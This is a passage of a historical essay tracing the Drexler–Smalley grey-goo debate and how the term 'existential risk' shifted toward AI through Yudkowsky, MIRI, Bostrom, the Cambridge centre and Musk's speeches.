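Smalley tried to show that assemblers were impossible. In *Scientific American* in September 2001, he argued that a machine placing a single atom would also have to control the atoms around it, since they take part in the reaction. The machine's fingers would be made of atoms too, so there would not be room for enough of them. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which the atom would tend to cling to the finger carrying it. If he was right, grey goo was impossible as well, because it depended on assemblers.

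Drexler answered in open letters in 2003 that he had never proposed any such fingers. Living cells contain molecular machines that bring molecules together to react in the right place, without picking up atoms one at a time. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed an exchange between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced them as two of nanotechnology's biggest advocates.

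Smalley now accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he said that enzymes need water, and that a system that works in water could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology". Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?*, which gives Drexler's side of the dispute, replies that chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes also work in solvents without water, and that some work on vapours. The institute was right about that, but it does not follow that anyone could build an assembler. The institute's evidence included calculations, for example of how a tool might place one carbon atom on a diamond surface, but no working machine.

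At the end of the exchange, Smalley told Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, concluded that the two men had talked past each other and that Smalley had abandoned scientific reasoning for an emotional appeal. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a New York organisation that studied policy on molecular manufacturing, also judged that Smalley had failed to show why Drexler's scheme could not work. KurzweilAI's *CRN analyzes Drexler-Smalley debate* (2003) quotes this judgement from Chris Phoenix, the Center's director of research. Phoenix was hardly neutral, since he and Drexler published a paper together six months later.

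Smalley was not neutral either. Baum, the magazine's deputy editor, observed that Smalley's objections went beyond science, because he also believed that speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. The Foresight Nanotech Institute said more harshly that he feared for a programme that paid for his own research. This financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it may help explain why he kept his conclusion after changing his argument.

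Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, used this exchange as a case study and asked why people had come to see it as a great scientific controversy. They examined the accepted accounts of the debate, how each man tried to define the field to suit himself, and the magazine's role. They call such publications "para-scientific", meaning that they have close ties to formal scientific publishing but also address other readers. In their account, Drexler and Smalley used the magazine to set the limits of nanotechnology, while people in para-scientific media used the two men for their own purposes. Many separate uncertainties about what nanotechnology might do were reduced to two irreconcilable positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research.

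Whether assemblers are possible and whether they would be dangerous are separate questions. By then, Drexler himself thought assemblers were possible but easy to make safe. That position was hard to see because the debate had only two sides.

### The prince and the headlines

Meanwhile, the public argument had become much louder. In November 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a thriller about a swarm of nanomachines that escapes from a laboratory. Its first printing was more than 1.5 million copies. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had campaigned against genetically modified crops, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research. *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* (Phillips, 2003) reported that researchers feared the kind of backlash that had damaged crop biotechnology. Governments had a lot of money at stake by then, and the United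 States had set aside the equivalent of £484 million for research grants that year.

At the end of April 2003, Prince Charles, now King Charles III, expressed concern about nanotechnology. The tabloids put grey goo on their front pages, and scientists ridiculed him. A member of parliament advised him to stick to subjects like modern architecture. Granqvist and Laurila list the prince among those publicly worried about grey goo, but this may reflect the headlines more than anything he said. News reports said he had acted after reading the ETC Group's report. ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) said that nobody yet knew how far his concerns went, and that if he shared the group's views, grey goo would not be his main worry.

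The group was more worried about nanoparticles and "green goo", its name for artificial organisms that might get out of control. Nanoparticles were already in sunscreens and tennis balls, and nobody had properly tested them. The group accused the industry of using grey goo as a straw man, since companies that refuted the robot scenario could appear to have answered every worry about nanotechnology. But the group was not entirely consistent, because later in the same document it reported that self-copying nanomachines were getting closer.

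Some scientists thought the group had a point about toxicity. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Smalley's own university, told Congress in April 2003 that the country had invested over a billion dollars in nanomaterials without hard data on their health and environmental effects. She told Phillips that about a tenth of the spending should go on toxicology. She also suggested that inflated promises encourage equally outlandish fears, which partly blamed nanotechnology's enthusiasts for the fear of grey goo.

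The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. In their July 2004 report, they saw no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future and recommended that regulators focus on manufactured nanoparticles. By then Drexler had published his own argument against the grey goo scenario.

### Why Drexler and Phoenix called grey goo obsolete

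In June 2004, Drexler and Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the Institute of Physics journal *Nanotechnology*. They rejected Smalley's claim that molecular manufacturing was impossible, but argued that the efficient way to do it would not involve anything resembling grey goo.

The original scheme needed assemblers that copied themselves because one robot the size of a bacterium can make only a minute amount. If each machine builds one more in every round of copying, one machine becomes about a thousand after ten rounds and about a billion after thirty. Drexler had first pictured these machines as free-floating robots that would gather to build large objects. To multiply out of control, such a robot would have to carry complete instructions for building itself, move around, find and process raw materials and energy from the natural world, and have no built-in limit on copying.

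Phoenix and Drexler replaced the free-floating robots with a factory in which rows of simple robot arms, fixed in place, would assemble products from purified chemicals. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper, says that an arm removed from such a factory would do nothing, like a light bulb taken out of its socket. The whole factory would be no more mobile than a desktop printer. Small machines could still help build more and larger ones, so production could grow exponentially, but people would control the process from outside and no single machine would have everything it needed to reproduce in the wild.

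According to this argument, grey goo could not happen by accident, because nobody would have a reason to build the parts that make it dangerous. An engineer would have to add them deliberately and with great difficulty, and the result would be worse at manufacturing. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (December 2003) notes that Drexler's 1992 technical book had already dropped free-floating assemblers. So the design that frightened Joy in 2000 had been out of date for eight years, at least among the people who had proposed it.

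This argument is a good reply to the fear of an accident, provided that molecular manufacturing would develop as Phoenix and Drexler expected, but a much weaker reply to the fear of deliberate misuse. Drexler conceded that no physical law forbids runaway replication, and the Center accepted that somebody might build grey goo deliberately and that grey goo might one day need its own policy. Bostrom had ranked deliberate misuse well above an accident, so the 2004 paper addressed the lesser of his two nanotechnology scenarios.

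Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about war. A country with nanofactories could quickly make huge numbers of powerful weapons, which would not need to copy themselves. A war fought with them would be existential in Bostrom's sense only if humanity never recovered. Treder (2003) had already set out the Center's policy in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*. The Center thought a permanent worldwide ban could not be enforced, and recommended a single development programme whose products would be widely available but restricted in use. Phoenix and Treder (2003) proposed a centrally controlled nanofactory for this purpose in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*.

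By 2004, the ETC Group, the Center and Drexler had all complained that grey goo was distracting people from more serious dangers. The ETC Group meant mainly untested particles and artificial life, while Drexler and the Center meant mainly weapons and arms races.

In *Times Higher Education* that June, Drexler wrote that he did not regret warning people, since it would have been irresponsible to describe only the benefits. But he regretted the name "grey goo", and wished he had chosen something "less appealingly alliterative". He thought the danger would have had a lower profile if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had begun sooner to describe factories instead of swarms. Others had already tried the name "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's ecosystems. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas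 and Ralph Merkle, calls it the more accurate term, but it never displaced "grey goo".

### The missing phrase

Nobody in this dispute lacked words for disaster, but the leading participants do not seem to have needed Bostrom's.

| Who | Words for the danger | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Joy, 2000 | "extinction risks" | An end to some lines of research |
| Treder, January 2003 | "extreme risks" | A single development programme |
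| ETC Group, mid-2003 | "a major threat to global survival" | Safety rules and an international convention on new technologies |
| Drexler, June 2004 | "worst-case scenario" | A discussion of deliberate misuse |

The phrase "existential risk" does not appear in Joy's essay, Treder's policy paper, the Center's statement on grey goo, Phillips's news report, the 2004 press release or Drexler's column. Joy wrote a year before Bostrom gave the phrase its technical meaning, but the other writers could have used it, because Bostrom's paper had been on the Foresight Institute's news site since May 2001 and Freitas had commented on it before publication. Six texts are a small sample, and the Center published much more, so someone in the field may well have used the phrase. But if it had been common, it would probably have appeared in at least one of them.

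People often say that public attention moved from nanotechnology to artificial intelligence. Urbanomic's *Parallel Minds* suggests that this happened partly because the nanobots never arrived and AI seemed likelier to fulfil the promises and threats of science fiction. That may be true of public attention, but the phrase "existential risk" seems to have had little or no place in the public debate about nanotechnology, so it probably did not spread from that debate to the one about AI.

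## How the term came to be mainly about AI

The phrase reached AI more directly. On 30 April 2001, eight days after the Foresight gathering ended, Eliezer Yudkowsky used it in an online argument about whether to slow down AI research. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000.

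Yudkowsky credited the word "existential" to Bostrom and asked him whether the paper was out yet. So people who knew Bostrom were using the technical sense before he announced the written version in May.

The other side agreed with Bill Joy and wanted researchers to wait until they were ready. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could eliminate existential risk and that the aim should be to minimise it. He compared a fixed 20 per cent risk with a gamble that offers a 1 per cent chance of no risk and a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk. The gamble's total risk is 59.4 per cent, almost three times as high, but people who cannot tolerate any existential risk will choose it because it is their only chance of avoiding the risk altogether. Yudkowsky thought that giving up AI research was a gamble of this kind, since "rogue factions" might then build AI in secret. His conclusion depends on the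 assumption that giving up the research would almost always make things worse.

Yudkowsky also argued that Friendly AI should come before nanotechnology, because success with AI would help more with nanotechnology than the other way round. Bostrom made nearly the same recommendation in his paper. Yudkowsky used the term to defend building a superintelligence, but he did not co-opt it, since he credited Bostrom and Bostrom shared his purpose.

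### From building an AI to reducing the risk from one

Before he founded the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky had been very worried about nanotechnology. In January 1999 he predicted that its first applications would be entirely destructive and that someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. This helps explain why he wanted to build AI quickly. In April 2001, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he told the Foresight Institute's readers that his institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explained that "Friendly" meant benevolent. Three years later, the institute's website still described it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", according to the blog post *The Singularity Institute* (2004).

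American charities state their mission in their annual tax filings. Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the mission from MIRI's earlier filings, and MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) gives the 2024 wording.

| Filing years | Stated mission |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | Develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" general AI |
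| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, support a research community, and "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" |
| 2013 and 2024 | "Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact" |

MIRI added human survival to its mission statement in 2010. In 2013 it moved building an AI to the end of a list of four purposes and added the words "as necessary". Building an AI is still listed as a purpose in the filing for 2024, although in May of that year MIRI published a strategy for halting the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. None of these mission statements contains the phrase "existential risk", but elsewhere in the filing for 2024 MIRI describes how its communications staff explain "AI existential risks" to policymakers and the public.

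The institute's thinking changed well before its official wording did. According to Rice, Yudkowsky realised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In 2005 the institute gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and at two meetings of futurists. But it continued to support attempts to build AI. In 2008 it helped found OpenCog, an AI project directed by the institute's head of research, Ben Goertzel. Two years later Goertzel published an essay called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

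By about 2010 the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) described itself as an organisation for reducing risk. Its *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* repeats Bostrom's point that an AI could kill people without malice, because it had other uses for the resources that keep them alive. The paper uses the terms "catastrophic risks" and "human extinction", and "existential risk" appears only in the titles of works it cites. The institute also used "catastrophic risks" in its 2011 strategic plan, where it called itself the only organisation dedicated to mitigating such risks from AI.

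The Singularity Institute was using plainer words for newcomers at the time, but the phrase "existential risk" was common among its supporters. Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI—An Examination*, went through the institute's tax filings before deciding to donate, and described it as working to reduce existential risk, "in particular artificial intelligence".

### The summit, the book and "x-risk"

Bostrom gave a talk called "Existential Risks and Artificial Intelligence" at the institute's first Singularity Summit, a one-day public conference at Stanford on 13 May 2006. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published a transcript, *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). Bostrom again put nanotechnological weapons first among the bangs, but he moved badly programmed superintelligence from fourth place to second, above nuclear war. He warned that the list was "to some extent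 arbitrary", so the new order is only slight evidence that he had changed his mind. He also said that the published estimates of total risk, including his own 25 per cent, were to some extent "grabbed from a hat".

Bostrom aimed part of the talk at philanthropists in the audience. He described an experiment in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People that insensitive to scale will probably neglect a danger to the whole future. He argued that even a tiny reduction in existential risk might be worth more than anything else a donor could do, at least on a utilitarian view. His list of possible measures included Friendly AI research, which was his hosts' own work, along with nanotechnology safety, disease surveillance and asteroid tracking. He did not claim that these were the best options.

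Three weeks later, in *Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) announced drafts of two chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was editing with Milan Ćirković. His email's subject line referred to "AI and existential risk", but the AI chapter's draft was called "Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk". Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, with the chapter retitled "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky meant the chapter to replace *Creating Friendly AI* as the standard introduction to the subject.

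Yudkowsky made a similar case at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, which Ronald Bailey covered for the magazine Reason in *The End of Humanity*. He said that an AI running a million times faster than a brain could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It could also rewrite its own code, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next. If its goals were wrong, people would have no second chance and nowhere to hide. But an AI with the right goals could help deal with the other dangers, so Yudkowsky called AI a "global catastrophic opportunity" as well as a risk. He recommended mathematical research on how to make AI friendly. Bailey called this recommendation "somewhat self-serving".

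In *Reply to AIRisk*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already attacked Yudkowsky's chapter. One of Yudkowsky's examples was an AI that is meant to make people smile but instead fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard thought this contradictory, since an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human face, and existing systems could already recognise particular people in surveillance video. But an AI might recognise the difference and still have been built to pursue the wrong goal. Hibbard's objection works better against the idea that engineers would fail to teach a system the difference.

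The abbreviation "x-risk" dates from about this time. The earliest example in the *x-risk* entry of Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, is the headline of the Bostrom transcript, from 8 September 2007. Bostrom himself said "existential risk" throughout the talk. The headline did not explain "X-Risk", which suggests that some readers already knew the term and that it is probably older. Word Spy defines it as a danger that could lead to human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition.

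One of the dictionary's later examples is from LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky set up in February 2009. In a November 2012 post there called "How can I reduce existential risk from AI?", Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, used "x-risk" to mean the risk of human extinction. The same year Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of ideas about dangerous AI. Its entry for Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill all but one human, is "Robots as an existential risk".

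LessWrong gave the term a much larger audience than a journal article or a conference could. By 2011 the site had more than 100,000 visitors a month, according to the institute. Its readers associated existential risk so closely with AI that one contributor objected. In *Other Existential Risks*, a post written while the institute still had its old name, the contributor reminded them that unsafe AI was "not the only existential risk" and pointed to the lectures from the Oxford conference. A commenter replied that existential risks were endless, but that AI should still get the most resources.

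### The 2008 survey and later lists

People who attended the Oxford conference, on 17–20 July 2008, did not yet treat AI as the main danger. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked them for the probability of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
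| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent for both nanotechnology weapons and AI, and nanotechnology accidents had a separate entry. For AI, the median chance of a billion deaths was also 5 per cent, so respondents seem to have thought that an AI that killed a billion people would probably kill everyone. For nanotechnology weapons, the median chance of a billion deaths was 10 per cent, twice the chance of extinction.

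The survey is better evidence of what this community thought important than of the actual odds, and its exact figures deserve little weight. Sandberg and Bostrom called it informal and advised taking the results with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and did not state how many people replied. Respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than other experts. Oddly, the median for extinction through nanotechnology weapons was higher than the median for extinction through all wars. That would make sense only if many respondents expected such weapons to kill outside a war, or had not compared their answers.

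The 2008 book already gave AI more space than nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI ran to 38 pages, while *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (Phoenix and Treder, 2008) had 23. But nanotechnology stayed on lists of existential risks for some years. In "The Future of Humanity", Bostrom (2009) named biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as sources of the century's most severe existential risks.

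*12 Risks with infinite impact* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) still listed nanotechnology as a separate global risk. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The Guardian reported on the list in *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'*, quoting a warning that atomically precise manufacturing could make it easy to build large arsenals.

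By 2018, a list of the greatest dangers could leave out nanotechnology. In *Facing Disaster*, Torres (2018) sorted them into environmental damage, emerging technologies that spread destructive power across society, and algorithms more intelligent than humans but with the wrong values. AI had its own class, while nanotechnology would fall into the second with biotechnology and similar technologies. Toby Ord's 2020 estimates also had a line for AI and none for nanotechnology. These omissions don't imply that either author thought nanotechnology harmless. Torres's second class describes much the same worry that had led Bostrom to put nanotechnology first, but a danger is easier to forget when it isn't listed by name.

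### Why nanotechnology dropped out

The usual explanation is that molecular nanotechnology stalled. That may be why it eventually disappeared from the lists, since nobody had built an assembler and its advocates had by then argued that grey goo was unlikely. But it does not explain why the Singularity Institute concentrated on AI from its foundation in 2000, when Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology could arrive at any time. There was also little sign in 2008 that the leading participants had given up on nanotechnology. At the Oxford conference that year, Phoenix and Treder still expected it to arrive in the next couple of decades.

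The enormous advances in AI surely helped the term to spread, but as an explanation they have the same problem with dates, because they came after people first applied the term to AI. Those people did not rely on recent progress. In 2008 Yudkowsky told the Oxford audience that existing computers were probably powerful enough for AI, but that researchers did not know how to program one. Around 2010 MIRI mentioned better algorithms, faster hardware and larger datasets, but conceded that without a clear picture of how to build AI, nobody could be confident it would arrive in the next several decades. It argued that the stakes were too high to rule out an earlier arrival.

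Judging by what people wrote at the time, the term most likely came to be mainly about AI because they expected superintelligence to settle the other problems, for good or ill. Yudkowsky made this argument in April 2001, as did Bostrom in his 2002 paper, and the institute was still making it around 2010, when it suggested that safe AI could help avert nuclear risks. A superintelligence could also invent nanotechnology itself, so anyone who expected AI to come first had less reason to study nanotechnology separately.

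The early case for hurrying to build AI, though, was partly that it could protect against nanotechnology. Without that threat, there is more reason to take time and make sure the AI is safe. The institute's mission also shifted toward safety, but the filings do not prove that reduced concern about nanotechnology was the cause, since Yudkowsky's change of mind about the morality of superintelligence would have had the same effect.

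Organisation probably mattered too, although participants seldom mention it. People concerned about AI had an institute, an annual conference and a popular website, and they used the phrase constantly. The best-known writers on nanotechnology had rarely used it. Even if everyone had kept rating the two dangers equally, newcomers would have come across the phrase mainly in discussions of AI.

### An early sceptic

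Some people who took the danger seriously did not think the institute could reduce it. In June 2010 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities to donors, said in *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame many people laughed at the subject. But he did not consider the institute a good place to give money.

In the comments, a reader asked how any ordinary charity could compete with even a small reduction in existential risk. Karnofsky agreed with the literal point but saw "an enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that people should support existential-risk charities. It bothered him that most of the arguments he heard would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposed project or the people running it. Projects with tangible results in the short or medium term were easier to check.

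He also compared the appeal to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment about someone who promises or threatens something so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. Karnofsky objected to relying on a story with no serious evidence behind it, because he could not think precisely enough to assign it a probability as low as it deserved. He would have paid to avert even a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had trusted the figure.

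Nick Beckstead, another commenter, answered with the example of voting. In some American swing states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and few people would call voting a mugging. An effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would reduce the risk by one in a billion. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve that. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because a voter can count on millions of others to take part. He also argued that people can be confident a probability is above some minimum without knowing its exact value.

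Karnofsky replied that he was not comfortable setting any minimum, however low, for the institute's chance of success. By this point the two disagreed about whether this particular organisation could do anything about the danger from AI, which Bostrom's arithmetic cannot settle. They no longer disagreed about whether AI was dangerous or how bad extinction would be. Another commenter raised the possibility that a charity trying to reduce existential risk might bring about the end of life. That worry was reasonable because the institute's stated mission still included developing self-improving AI.

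Karnofsky still held this view in January 2012 and published a longer critique that May. The institute was small at the time, with revenue of about $915,000 in 2010, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Karnofsky later co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that gave the institute $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years.

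## Cambridge, Superintelligence and Elon Musk: the term reaches the news

In 2012 Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had co-founded Skype and donated to the Singularity Institute, helped bring the phrase "existential risk" to the University of Cambridge. In the summer of 2011 he had shared a taxi in Copenhagen with the philosopher Huw Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge. As Price recalled in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard that AI might be dangerous, but had never met anyone in the software business who took the idea so seriously. He introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, who was more worried about biotechnology, and the three proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

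The University of Cambridge announced the plan on 25 November 2012. The centre had no staff at that point and was still looking for money, according to a comment by a project manager at Bostrom's Oxford institute on *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a LessWrong discussion. The founders wanted Cambridge's reputation as much as its money. Price said that the subject deserved "academic respectability", and argued that if the risks were significant, researchers would add to the danger by ignoring them because they sounded like science fiction.

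Price wrote that the founders used "existential risks" to mean, roughly, catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technologies. This leaves out asteroids, which were on Bostrom's list, and any permanent loss of potential that people would survive. The university's public material also left out lost potential. Its announcement referred to "extinction-level" risks, and its fundraising page, *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of our species. People at the centre, however, kept the fuller definition. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told an interviewer for the Templeton World Charity Foundation that they also counted anything that might "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing", and his first example was an asteroid.

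Price argued that people dominate other species because of their intelligence, which evolved under tight biological constraints, such as a head that has to fit through the birth canal. Machines would not have those constraints, so they might one day control the environment better than people do. Price saw no good grounds for confidence that humanity would survive this in reasonable shape, but he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi.

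### "Terminator studies"

Many news outlets reported the plan as a story about killer robots. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had a picture from *The Terminator*, and Fox News told its readers that Cambridge would open a center for "Terminator studies". A contributor to the LessWrong discussion checked 16 news stories and found that eight had a picture from the Terminator films and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only New Scientist's report, Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012), had no such picture and no mention of Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Forum members had picked these stories from more than a hundred, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

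The comparison misrepresented the argument. In the films, a military computer system becomes self-aware and attacks people. Price was worried about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". He compared humanity's possible future to the situation of gorillas, which are dying out because people control the environment to suit themselves, even though people aren't hostile to them. The headlines also made robots look like the centre's only subject, though its founders had included nuclear war, climate change and biotechnology in its scope.

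Anders Sandberg, who had run the 2008 survey with Bostrom, worried that the pictures would make people dismiss the subject. Writing on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, he argued that people reject some ideas as silly before looking at the evidence, and that anything linked to a silly idea starts to look silly too. Researchers could choose a term so bland that newspapers would ignore it, such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but then the public and grant-makers might not care about the results. They could also play down everything radical, but they would soon be trying to silence colleagues who mentioned it, or arguing that those colleagues were not doing proper research. Nanotechnology scientists had treated Drexler similarly. Sandberg preferred to lead people slowly from one sensible claim to the next, though he admitted that this might take a lifetime.

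Others who already used the term were pleased. The project manager from Oxford disliked some of the coverage but wrote, "Even the term getting out there is a positive!" Another contributor recalled the economist Robin Hanson's view that prominent academics avoid unlikely topics until they become fashionable, and then take them over. The contributor was happy with that if it reduced existential risk. The original users therefore expected a takeover and welcomed it, and Tallinn, one of their own donors, had helped to start it. The term was adopted rather than co-opted, although its public definition had already begun to drift.

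### *Superintelligence* and Hawking's warnings

Bostrom's 2002 paper had covered many dangers, but his book *Superintelligence* (2014) was about the danger from superintelligent AI. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) summarised the view Bostrom shared with several other writers, that the first superintelligence would be friendly or hostile depending on its goals, and that the result would be close to the best or the worst anyone can imagine. They thought hostility would usually come from a mistake in specifying the goals, or from goals that did not stay fixed. Pueyo objected that this treated the danger as a technical problem and ignored politics, since a superintelligence that served capitalist markets perfectly could still be terrible for most people.

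Bostrom's advice also seems to have changed. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence to come early, partly as protection against nanotechnology. The philosopher Nicholas Agar later understood him to be suggesting that people should delay or rethink progress in AI. Agar (2016) replied with *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, in the same journal as the 2002 paper. He accepted that AI raised problems nobody could yet solve, but argued that people can reasonably expect to solve some problems that are still unsolved.

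On 1 May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was far better known than Bostrom, and three other scientists, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote in The Independent that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a review of British newspaper coverage, also quotes Hawking's warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and his remark that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". Bostrom makes the same point about competence in his story about the AI that turns the solar system into a calculator.

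Journalists supplied the phrase "existential risk", which does not appear in any of the remarks by Hawking that Nerlich quotes. In December 2015, for example, the Financial Times reported that well-known entrepreneurs and scientists had been warning of the "existential risk" that AI poses to humanity.

### Musk's two statements

On 24 October 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". He compared developing it to "summoning the demon" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulation, perhaps at the international level. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described the threat as one "to mankind", although Musk had said only "our".

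Musk could have taken his words from the older political phrase, which was very common by then. In January 2015 The Spectator's language columnist, Dot Wordsworth, called it a cliché in *Existential threat* and complained that some people used it to mean just a deadly threat. But Musk also knew the researchers' version. CSER, the Cambridge centre, noted that he had joined its advisory board several months before the speech and had tweeted about *Superintelligence*.

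In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", as The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) reported. He said governments usually regulate after a disaster, but with AI that would be too late. He complained that people would not know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. In coverage of the same speech, WBUR's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* used "existential risk" in its headline, while Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* reported an "existential threat to humanity".

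| Date | Who | Term | What is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom | existential risk | Earth-originating intelligent life, or its potential |
| January 2013 | Price | existential risk | our species |
| October 2014 | Musk at MIT | existential threat | "our", with nothing more specific |
| July 2017 | Musk to the governors | existential risk | human civilization |
| July 2017 | Discover | existential threat | humanity |

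"Threat" began to replace "risk" before Musk's speeches. Two days after the Cambridge announcement, Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) cited experts as saying that machines might be an "existential threat to humans". The change matters a little because a risk can be tiny and still worth reducing, whereas "threat" suggests that the danger is real and perhaps close.

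The loss of the clause about potential matters more, because a permanent dictatorship no longer counts. Musk's phrase "human civilization" does not restore the clause, since a civilisation can collapse and later recover, but few readers would have noticed the difference. After five years of Terminator pictures and Hawking's "end of the human race", they would naturally have taken the term to mean that machines may kill everyone. Nobody needed to plan this change, which came about because Cambridge shortened a definition, reporters replaced one familiar word with another, and Musk spoke loosely to a live audience.

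It is harder to say whether Musk co-opted the term. Both times he asked for regulation, a purpose Bostrom would hardly have rejected. But Musk also used the danger to explain his own projects. In December 2015, between the two speeches, he helped found OpenAI, a non-profit research company, and became its co-chairman. Its first blog post, by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, said that human-level AI might greatly benefit society, but might also greatly damage it "if built or used incorrectly". Musk later founded Neuralink, which makes devices to connect brains to computers, because, he said, "Existential risk is too high not to".

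Critics later argued that company founders gain from such warnings. Musk had asked for regulation more than a year before OpenAI existed, so his original purpose cannot have been to protect that company. He had already invested in another AI company, Vicarious, though he said he did so to monitor the risks. Among people who used the term, Yudkowsky had already warned about AI while trying to build it in 2001.

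### What AI researchers objected to

After the governors' meeting, Discover asked five people who worked on AI or wrote about it to respond. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, came closest to rejecting the danger itself. He called Musk's concern an "obsession" that distracted people from AI's effects on jobs and weapons, and wanted the public to separate science from science fiction. He also opposed a new regulator, saying AI "needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming".

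Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, objected mainly to the timing. Most of the 300 leading researchers he had surveyed thought that machines as smart as humans were at least 50 years away, and he expected safety researchers to have worked out safeguards by then. But he agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating, beginning with "the stupid AI we have today", such as biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. Martin Ford, who had written a book about robots and jobs, called Musk's concerns legitimate but thought the danger was probably at least 30 to 50 years off. He opposed immediate restrictions because the United States was competing with China.

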